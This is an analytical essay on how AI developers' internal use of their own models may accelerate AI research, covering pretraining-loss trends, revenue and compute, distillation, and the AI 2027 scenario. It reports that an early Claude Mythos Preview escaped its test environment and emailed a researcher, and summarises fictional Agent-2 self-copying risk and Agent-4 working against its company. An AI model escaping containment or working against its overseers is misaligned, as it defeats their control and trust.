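### OpenAI's pretraining record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes pretraining loss as a common yardstick for developers and publishes OpenAI's own figures, although they show competitors where the company stands. For each of 13 models since GPT-3.5, the company measured how well the base model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts a fixed set of internal code that OpenAI had kept out of training.

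The measure is log-perplexity, the logarithm of perplexity, and lower values mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right next piece of text a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data and found a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, more than it had from 2022 to the break. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each further increase in compute normally brings a smaller improvement.

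The sevenfold figure and METR's twofold figure for Anthropic are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. Nobody knows how many index points a given drop in loss is worth, and the number may vary. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which the loss record leaves out.

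General capability indexes do not show the break in trend seen in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note from 5 December, which offers the hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output, such as long reasoning, before they answer. METR says the note had less review than its usual research. The test set may also matter, because a company that trains its models on more and better code will do well at predicting code, regardless of how they perform on other tasks.

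The loss record also doesn't show what caused the break, and the dates count against AI researchers as the main cause. OpenAI's internal coding agents increased their share of its research compute a hundredfold in the six months before July 2026, so most of that growth came after February. A model released in February finished pretraining even earlier. Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. If that is right, the improvement so far came mainly from other sources, and a company's pace can change this much without much help from internal AI labour. Agents may still have helped sustain the steeper trend since the break, much as METR thinks happened at Anthropic.

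OpenAI also claims to have built an automated research intern, a goal that its chief executive, Sam Altman, set in October 2025 for September 2026. Interns mostly carry out work that others assign, which is where the evidence of AI ability is strongest. Calling the system an intern doesn't show how fast research progresses with or without it, so the label adds less to the case than the loss data or even Anthropic's 26%.

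### Models in use before release

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case from 2026 of a company using a model that was unavailable to the public. Anthropic announced it in April but gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Fred Talks (2026) reprints an article by Kai Williams on why Anthropic thought the model too dangerous to release. Williams reports that an early version broke out of its restricted test environment and emailed Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at the company. Customers in general got access to a model of the same class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with added safeguards.

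In Kwa's figures, code per contributor at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when he thinks staff had Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when he thinks they had Mythos Preview. Code per contributor therefore more than doubled before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If every line is counted at full value, the formulas from the earlier table imply that the pace of research rose from 1.29 to 1.62 times its level without AI. If researchers had used only the earlier models that quarter, research would have been about 20% slower.

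That number is rough, but it is closer than the others to the loss from a waiting period. It is much smaller than the loss from a complete ban because the older models stay in use. It would be too high if part of the jump came from people getting better at using agents, or from Mythos writing more code of little value. As models improve, the gap between the newest model and the one before it could grow or shrink, and two quarters of data are too few to show which.

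To account for the gap between internal and public models, METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This put a model that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the others. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes an OpenAI loss chart that extends past GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, to an unreleased internal one. An outsider following product launches would miss both unreleased models.

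Companies also use the same model differently from their customers. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times more compute than the public does. The figure is clearly loose, but it is plausible that companies use more, because a developer can put thousands of agents on one research problem at cost, with access to its own code and clusters. This may affect the speed of research more than a head start of a few months, and outsiders do not gain the same advantage when the model is released.

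Withholding Mythos Preview from general sale did not visibly slow Anthropic down, as the weak form of the claim predicts, in which release has only a slow effect. But the company kept selling its other models, and the income and customer use from them continued to support its research. The episode therefore shows that a company can go a few months without selling its newest model, but not what would happen if it sold nothing.

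### The comparison no company has made

All the evidence here comes from companies where AI use rose along with nearly everything else. No developer has cut its internal use of AI while keeping its staff, chips and sales the same. METR could rule out one rival explanation, faster growth in training compute, but had to use judgement to weigh the others.

Even without a controlled cut in AI use, one can ask whether progress sped up as internal use grew over the year. If AI labour drives the pace, Anthropic's progress should have kept accelerating as the share of research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26%. METR's main estimate cannot show whether it did, because it gives one average rate for the whole period since October 2025. Even a constant rate would be compatible with a growing contribution from AI. On Cotra's account, AI has to supply more and more labour just to hold the faster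 pace, because the remaining ideas are harder. A sceptic can read the same constant rate as a sign that AI adds little.

The delay between research and results makes this harder, because the models whose scores METR analysed came from research done months earlier, when Claude led far less of it. Any effect of the August share should appear in models that Anthropic finishes in late 2026 and 2027. If those models stay on the earlier trend, and no slowdown in compute or hiring explains it, that would count seriously against the claim.

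A company could get an answer sooner by staggering access. It could give a new model to randomly chosen teams first and to the others a few weeks later, then compare how many of each team's ideas survive testing at scale. The teams share code and results, so the late ones would benefit from the early ones' work and the comparison would understate the effect. It would still be better evidence than a Slack poll. Some teams would work more slowly for a few weeks, and Anthropic may be unwilling to accept even that. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to "close the loop" of AI building AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

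## How public products feed AI research

Selling access to AI models can speed up research at the company or elsewhere, contrary to the strong form of the claim, which is that sales have no effect on the speed of a takeoff. Customers' payments fund chips, and their use of a model produces training data. Outsiders also build AI with the models they rent, and rivals train their own models on a public model's answers. These effects usually take longer to speed up research than giving a new model to the company's own staff.

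### Revenue and compute

Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate, and Anthropic's revenue tripled in three months. Todd doubted that Anthropic could keep this up, because there weren't enough chips to serve so many customers.

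Until 2026, investors had covered these companies' losses. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that a megawatt of computing capacity costs a developer $10–15 million a year. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt that serves customers. At a cost of $12.5 million, the profit on one such megawatt pays for three more, before salaries and other expenses.

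Dylan Patel also estimated that developers use about 50% of their compute for research, 10% for final training runs and 40% for serving customers. This customer share is twice that of Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company. To cover the cost of all the compute, the part serving customers has to earn 2.5 times its own cost, or about $31 million per megawatt.

In the short run, though, serving customers uses chips that could go to research. A company that stopped selling could raise research's share of its compute from 50% to 90% almost at once. The table shows the units of compute available for research at a company that starts with 100 units in total and triples that total every year, roughly the recent pace at OpenAI and Anthropic.

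| Months from now | Keeps selling | Stops selling, gets no more chips | Stops selling, chips on order arrive for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| 6 | 87 | 90 | 156 |
| 12 | 150 | 90 | 270 |
| 18 | 260 | 90 | 270 |
| 24 | 450 | 90 | 270 |

Even if no more chips arrive, a company that stops selling has more research compute for about six months than one that keeps selling. If the chips on order still arrive, the advantage lasts about a year and a half, but someone has to pay for them without sales revenue. Investors might do so if they expected the company to build superintelligence. After two years, the company that kept selling has between 1.7 and 5 times as much research compute as the one that stopped. So the strong form is wrong over years, though over a few months sales may even slow a company's research.

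Dylan Patel expects developers to shift compute from customers to research even as each megawatt earns more, because they will value the research more highly. He thinks the only reason to serve customers on such a large scale is to pay for more training compute.

### How long a data centre takes

It takes time to turn revenue into chips. Epoch AI estimated the delay between planning an investment in compute and using it.

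| What the developer has to do | Typical investment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A determined company can beat these times. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI expected the longer delays at larger scales to slow the growth of compute, but growth hasn't slowed yet. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025, and Dylan Patel expected its capacity to go from 2 gigawatts to more than 5 during 2026.

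Developers avoid some of the delay by signing contracts early. A cloud company usually finds a customer before it builds, then borrows against the customer's commitment. Lenders therefore respond to expected sales, and a collapse in sales would first affect data centres that didn't yet have financing. A developer can also outbid others for chips that are already running. SpaceX built capacity before it had a customer, then rented it to Anthropic and Google for $25–40 million a megawatt, two to three times the usual price. Renting existing chips is the fastest way to turn revenue into research, but only a few companies have spare ones to rent out.

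Heron, the hypothetical model introduced earlier, goes on sale on 1 September 2027. If its revenue pays for a data centre that takes one to two years to build, the new chips come into use between September 2028 and September 2029. Heron agents began running experiments for Osprey on 3 May 2027, at least 16 months earlier. A company can give its researchers a new model within days of deciding it is ready, though it may choose to wait. According to Dylan Patel, OpenAI had not yet given its new Astra model to most of its staff in August 2026.

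A company's revenue depends more on selling a good model than on selling its newest one. But if it holds back its best model for long enough, rivals' models catch up with the ones it sells. It then earns less per megawatt and can't outbid others for chips as easily.

### Data from customers

When customers use a model, they create records of what they ask for, which answers they reject and where agents get stuck. Developers can turn these records into reinforcement learning tasks for the next model. The delay between one model's release and an early version of the next trained on this data is roughly one training cycle. If Osprey follows the same schedule as Heron, data from Heron's customers can enter Osprey's reinforcement learning in mid-December. Researchers then get an early version of Osprey at the end of January, five months after Heron went on sale.

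Developers seem to get much of their most useful data from sources other than their public products. Many business customers won't let a developer train on their data, and Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes "we will never train on your data" as the winning sales pitch. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that developers instead spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and cites guesses that they use around 20% of their compute to generate data. The blogger invertedpassion puts the data industry at $10 billion in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026). Data firms hire experts in fields such as private equity to design simulated workplaces with tasks and scoring, and developers buy thousands of these.

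Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data improved pretraining more than better designs did, and that the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic data (text generated by models). Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that machine learning researchers can do this work without being experts in anything else. Public datasets leave out whatever companies learn from their customers' private data, so the study could not measure its value.

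In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel observed that the three leading developers kept trading places. This suggests that having the most users did not give a company a large advantage, though user data may still have sped up all three by similar amounts. The returns from user data probably diminish, too. A passage quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggests that the first 1,000 agents working as consultants would each learn a great deal on the job, but the next 1,000 would learn less.

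### Outside developers and distillation

Outsiders can start using a model for AI research on the day of its release, and some of the benefit returns to its developer. Firms that sell training tasks, for example, can use public models to produce those tasks faster, and the developer then trains its next model on them. Academic researchers can also publish methods they found with a public model. The developer still has to notice such a method and test it at scale, so this second route probably takes at least several months.

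Outsiders have limited compute for such work. OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30% of the AI compute added worldwide in 2026, and Dylan Patel expects them to take 40–50% in 2027. Developers also restrict what outsiders can do with public models. Patel complained that Anthropic had limited Mythos so heavily that outsiders couldn't use it to make models run more efficiently.

A rival can also learn from a public model by distillation, which means sending it a large number of prompts and training another model on the answers. Smaller companies can multiply their effective compute severalfold in this way, according to Transformer, and Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing so illicitly. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory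 names six Chinese AI firms...*

People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed US official as saying Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Dylan Patel estimates that the leading Chinese developers, apart from ByteDance, have at most 100–200 megawatts of compute each. That is 2–4% of what he expects Anthropic to have at the end of 2026, yet their models are not far behind. Distillation could explain this, but so could the way frontier companies use their compute. Pretraining Mythos took less than 200 megawatts for about two months, while most of Anthropic's compute went into research on what would work. A follower that learns what works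 from papers or newly hired staff can skip much of that research.

Distillation probably takes a few months, since the rival has to collect the model's answers and train on them. It mostly brings followers closer to the frontier, because a model trained on another model's answers mainly learns what that model could already do. So it affects how many companies can take part in a takeoff more than how fast the leader progresses. Rivals can't distil a model that stays inside the company unless they steal it or its outputs.

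### The argument that superintelligence needs wide deployment

Public use helps research through all these channels, but Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that it is indispensable. He expects automated AI research to produce systems that excel on benchmarks and fail at most real work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

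Reed starts from the premise that models get good at what they practise. AI companies have plenty of practice material for coding, because the code on the internet is itself the finished work. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, on chess commentary instead of games. He thinks learning more from each example wouldn't help, because for many tasks there are no examples.

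He gives two reasons why simulations can't fill the gap. First, an AI in a data centre has no way to check whether a simulated task resembles the real one. Even on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Second, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that whether a product or business decision is good depends on how millions of people respond to it, and they reveal their preferences only by acting in a market. That information doesn't exist until someone offers the product, so no simulator could contain it.

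If this is right, companies will have to put AI to work throughout the economy and persuade customers to share what it learns, or build businesses of their own. Reed concludes that AI policy's growing focus on internal use may be misplaced.

He weakens that conclusion in a footnote that exempts coding, where he says Anthropic clearly benefits from being its own customer. Much of AI research is writing code and running experiments, and the company can see the results without selling anything. So internal use could still make AI research much faster, even if the resulting systems were poor at running a factory. But his best example of a misleading score, SWE-bench, comes from coding, so he may grant the exception too easily.

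Reed has since taken a harder line, telling Transformer that AI research itself requires many skills that people learn through real-world experience, such as research taste, running huge clusters and making the chips. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to collect enough data for a first attempt, and that the attempt would then fail. He thinks such delays would lengthen a takeoff by several years.

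Dwarkesh Patel had made a related argument in a Dwarkesh Podcast piece in December 2025. He described a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do that, but would have to train again for the next laboratory's slides and for every other small part of the job. People are valuable because they learn such things on the job. Patel therefore expected a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which agents learn from doing jobs all over the economy and return what they have learned to a shared model. He thought AI would need another 5 to 10 years to learn on the job as well as people do.

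He also considered the reply that automated researchers would invent a better way to learn, but he found it "super implausible" that AI without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people had worked on for most of a century.

### The replies and Patel's change of mind

In Forethought's answer, Tom Davidson distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning method can master both games, as AlphaZero did. The transformer, developed for text, also works for images and sound. Davidson expects automated researchers to develop a method that learns from as few examples as people need, test it on computer tasks they haven't used before, and keep revising it until it transfers well.

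AI would still need some data from each job. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, they would provide about 300 years of experience. Davidson admits that companies might refuse, since their knowledge often protects them from competitors. He suggests that developers could pay them with shares, or train a separate model on a company's data that only that company may use. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most work within a year of the software explosion.

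Davidson accepts that a shortage of data would slow the explosion. Once AI surpasses the best human researchers, it can no longer learn from their examples, and it has to learn each new technique without the millions of tutorials and programs it had for the old ones. But he thinks this makes each step harder by about the same factor, so the steps would still get shorter. For example, steps of 4, 3 and 2.25 months might become 6, 4.5 and 3.4 months. He would be surprised if the explosion took more than twice as long.

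This depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. In the example, each step takes 75% as long as the one before. If the handicap grew by a third with each step, all the steps would take equally long and progress would stop accelerating. Reed suggests it might grow because AI's scores mean less the further it gets from tasks that people have checked. Neither Reed nor Davidson has data showing whether this happens. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) argues for publishing the relevant data, which AI companies hold. In it, Davidson repeats that he doesn't expect a data bottleneck to stop an explosion.

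In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI could match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Progress in mathematics, including AI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, was an important reason. Patel argues that the same abilities will matter even more in AI research. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas AI developers mainly want methods that work, and they can measure whether a method does. He also cites the growth of internal use. The 10% of OpenAI researchers who used internal coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August.

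Patel now accepts the reply he found implausible in December. The results in mathematics support it, because they show that when AI can check its answers, it can solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades. They don't show whether a company can measure general ability without customers. Patel suggests measuring it by the loss on unseen text, or by how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. The loss is a doubtful guide, since general capability indexes don't show the recent break in OpenAI's loss. The video game is a better test because it measures learning directly, though Reed could fairly object that games don't represent the economy well.

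A company's AI might also be dangerous without general ability. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the head of the Alignment Research Center explains why people might have very little chance of competing with or controlling a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

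### What a limit on internal use would leave open

A limit on internal use leaves all four channels open if the company may still train and sell models. In the first few months, these channels would replace little of the lost research labour. New data centres would open on the same dates as before, and customer data would take about five months to reach the next model. The fastest substitute would be outsiders who rent the model and do the forbidden research themselves, but they have less compute for experiments and no access to the company's code.

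Revenue matters far more over years. In the formula Kwa used, the pace of research is proportional to compute^0.45 if labour stays the same. If a complete ban on internal use halved the pace, roughly as Cotra's figures implied, the company would need 2^(1/0.45), or about 4.7, times as much compute to return to its old speed. If its compute tripled every year, this would take about 17 months. In practice it would take longer because ideas get harder to find, and the company would by then have been much faster without the ban. But a developer with growing sales could eventually buy enough compute to regain its old speed.

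The dispute between Reed and Forethought affects what a limit on internal use could achieve in the long run. If Reed is right, companies under a limit would keep collecting from their customers the real-world practice that he thinks superintelligence still requires. If Forethought is right, most of the need for customers' data comes after AI has taken over AI research, so a limit would delay that stage too.

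## Scenario forecasts built on internal AI researchers

Growth models, experiments and company records each deal with one part of a takeoff. A scenario combines these parts in a dated story about what companies, governments and AI systems do. The best-known scenario about internal AI researchers is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025). In it, one company uses each new model to build the next and could reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

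The team based its numbers on models and judgement, and also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Up to the end of 2026, the forecast mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, AI's contribution to research changes those trends, and the forecast becomes much less certain. The team thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than in the scenario.

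In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to argue about. If a story makes ten independent assumptions that are each 80% likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 11%. A scenario can therefore show that a path is coherent, but not that it is likely.

The team did not think this scenario was the most likely outcome overall. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the material as a readable story, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* thinking of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

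Other organisations write several scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* uses two variables, one of which is whether AI-automated research drives rapid growth or progress levels off. Presenting several scenarios makes readers less likely to mistake one for the forecast. *AI 2027* has the advantage of giving dates and quantities that can be checked against events.

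### The models in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors that focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. The scenario's progress multiplier is the number of weeks OpenBrain would need without AI to match one week of algorithmic progress with AI. The multiplier includes time spent waiting for experiments but excludes growth in compute, which accounts for about half of ordinary AI progress in the scenario. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

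| Date in the story | Newest internal model | What it does | Multiplier | OpenBrain's best public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Helps researchers, mainly with code | 1.5 | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Works in teams, each managed by a researcher | 3 | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Does all the coding, with 200,000 copies | 4 | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | Improved Agent-3 | Does most of the research, with 250,000 copies | 10 | Agent-1 |
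| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does research better than any human, with 300,000 copies | 50 | Agent-3-mini |

OpenBrain finishes Agent-1 in late 2025 and releases it a few months later, once competitors' public models have caught up with its previous model. In late 2026 it releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much. By January 2027, the latest version of Agent-1 doubles the pace of algorithmic progress.

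Agent-1 also helps to train Agent-2, which is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering. Its research taste, or judgement about what to study and which experiments to run, only matches a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist's. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, officially because the model could hack into servers and copy itself, but also because the company wants to focus on research.

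Thousands of Agent-2 copies then help find two major improvements. One lets a model reason and remember without writing its thoughts down as text. The other trains a model to reach quickly the answers it could previously reach only with much more computation. These improvements lead to Agent-3, whose copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders running at 30 times human speed. This raises the multiplier only to 4, because coding is just one part of research and experiments still need chips.

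OpenBrain next has Agent-3 build environments to train its own weaker skills, including research taste. By June, the company spends 6% of its compute on running Agent-3 copies and 25% on experiments. Most of its human researchers no longer contribute much, though removing all of them would halve the pace of research. OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to the public in July, four months after Agent-3 started work. By September, one copy of Agent-4 is a better researcher than any human, and the copies run at about 50 times human speed. In the "race" ending, superintelligence arrives in December.

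### What the story assumes about internal use

The multipliers make it possible to calculate how much of the story's speed comes from internal use. If the multiplier is 4 from March through May, 10 in June and July, and 25 in August (the story's value for that month), OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in those six months as people alone would make in 57 months. The table shows how long the same progress would take if the company restricted its researchers to older models.

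| Models available to OpenBrain's researchers | Time needed |
|---|---|
| The newest, as in the story | 6 months |
| Nothing newer than Agent-2 | 19 months |
| Nothing newer than Agent-1 | 29 months |
| None | 57 months |

Cancelling the July release of Agent-3-mini would not change any of these times, because revenue from it would come too late to pay for new data centres by September. The company does depend on sales, with $35 billion in revenue in 2026 against $40 billion in compute costs. The scenario therefore fits the weak form of the claim about internal use, in which releases affect progress, but slowly.

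Its multipliers are assumptions, so it does not provide evidence for that claim. For each step towards superintelligence, the team estimated how long people would need and then shortened that time according to how much AI would help. A reader who doubts that AI labour can have such a large effect will also doubt the dates.

The later multipliers also depend on how easily AI labour can replace experiments. If labour and compute have equal weights in the two-input formula used earlier, no amount of labour can raise the multiplier to 50 unless σ is at least 0.85. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, σ has to be at least 0.91. If σ is about 0.7, as estimated for manufacturing, the scenario's multiplier would level off soon after March 2027.

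Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, uses it for research. But DeepCent still progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips.

The outside world sees little of this. OpenBrain had promised to show its models to the British government's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as external release, so the institute learns nothing about Agent-3. The scenario later splits into its "race" and "slowdown" endings over whether to keep using Agent-4 internally. In October 2027, after signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, some researchers ask a joint committee of company and government representatives to stop all internal use of it. Executives object that DeepCent is only two months behind.

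### Comparing the story with events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the team's first check of their predictions, estimated in early 2026 that quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A simple average over individual predictions, which the team considered a worse guide, gave 75%. At the 65% pace, the takeoff that spans 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, not accounting for slower growth in compute and staff. In July 2026, with more data, the team raised their estimate to about 75%.

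According to a passage quoted on Second Thoughts, the graders estimated that AI's uplift, the amount by which it speeds up work, was only 17% of the prediction, far below the 65% average. Much of that average came from benchmark scores and data centre construction. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later exceeded it. So in early 2026, data centre construction roughly matched the scenario, but much of the research speed-up that drives the scenario was missing.

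By November the comparison looked very different. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which they put five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They started from METR's estimate that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the company.

A simpler conversion gives Anthropic a smaller lead over the scenario. If half of ordinary progress comes from algorithms, the story's multipliers of 2 and 3 correspond to overall speed-ups of 1.5 and 2. A speed-up of 1.7 falls between those provided by the latest Agent-1 and by Agent-2 in January 2027, which puts Anthropic two or three months ahead. That lead is uncertain because METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace 1.3 times the old one. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would then be a speed-up of about 1.2, roughly the story's level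 in early 2026. Given METR's range, Anthropic could be ahead of the scenario or more than six months behind it.

So far, the public has had better access to new models than in the scenario. Anthropic's customers waited two months for a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, while OpenBrain still hasn't released Agent-2 after four months. But OpenBrain doesn't start withholding its best models until January 2027, so it is too early to test this part of the scenario.

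### The November 2026 revision

The group's forecasts first moved later and then earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. In July 2025, the team pushed back its median date for a superhuman coder by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An Automated Coder is an AI so good at coding that a company with it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

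In August, the group changed how it forecasts this milestone. It had relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. The forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

The November revision was much larger. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before the revision, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, with a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 now range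 from 35% to 65%.

METR's report was the biggest single reason. Lifland and colleagues combined it with other data in several ways.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
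| Extend the gain in speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model by Tom Davidson, assuming software alone can sustain an explosion | During 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use data from the same company, Anthropic. If its recent pace is unusual, or if METR has overestimated how much AI contributed to it, many of the dates are too early.

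The February date needs particular caution. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model had put the probability of a 1.7 speed-up by November below 4%. Keeping only the runs that match selects the few in which AI happened to improve very fast, so they reach the milestone early. But a result this unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt the model or the measurement. Lifland and colleagues examined why their model had been wrong and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

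Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that the November forecast partly combines. Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until superintelligence. A doubled pace rules out the view that extra labour is nearly useless without more chips, provided that AI labour caused most of the doubling. Even then, chips could run short later, or larger training runs could be needed to get the benefit of new algorithms.

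### Ege Erdil and other slower forecasts

Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI may change the world dramatically, but he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. In their conversation with Patel, Erdil attributed the difference mainly to one premise, the software-only singularity, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. He doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that the loop would continue through many orders of magnitude and perhaps compress ten years of progress into six months.

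Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Two people could agree about automation and still disagree as much as he and Erdil do. Suppose both give automation an 80% chance before 2029, but one gives a 65% chance that a rapid explosion follows in time and the other gives 25%. Their overall probabilities are then 52% and 20%. Data on how much research AI does today would not bring them much closer, because they disagree about what happens after AI does all of it.

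They also disagree about how long AI's present weaknesses will last. According to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected slow change in 2025 because AI was poor at acting independently, at common sense and at routine physical tasks. He thought these abilities would be harder to automate than mathematics or coding because evolution had spent so long producing them. Kokotajlo expects faster research to remove such limits fairly quickly, including models' need for enormous amounts of data. Forethought and Reed have a similar dispute over whether AI can learn general skills inside a data centre.

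On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Erdil expected the full automation of remote work to take about another 30 years. His median is now 2040, some 15 years earlier. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and can control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Neither achievement would do much to settle his disagreement with Kokotajlo, who expects at least as much. A better test would be whether progress at the leading companies keeps getting faster while their compute grows no faster than before.

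Other researchers hold views in between. *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), a Chinese-language article by 张, reports on a conversation between Patel and three of them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thought AI could surpass top experts at all computer-based work in three to four years. All three found it credible that AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years.

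Patel also asked them what the most likely explanation would be if no intelligence explosion had happened by 2036. Schulman pointed to models' poor research judgement, which users tend to notice only after the first excitement over a new release. Beren Millidge of Zyphra suggested that AI might excel on every benchmark and still fail in the real world. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten thought that further progress might need a fundamentally new method that existing AI can't invent. Someone can therefore expect internal AI researchers to be extremely useful and still doubt that they will cause an explosion.

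### *AI 2040*, a deliberately slowed takeoff

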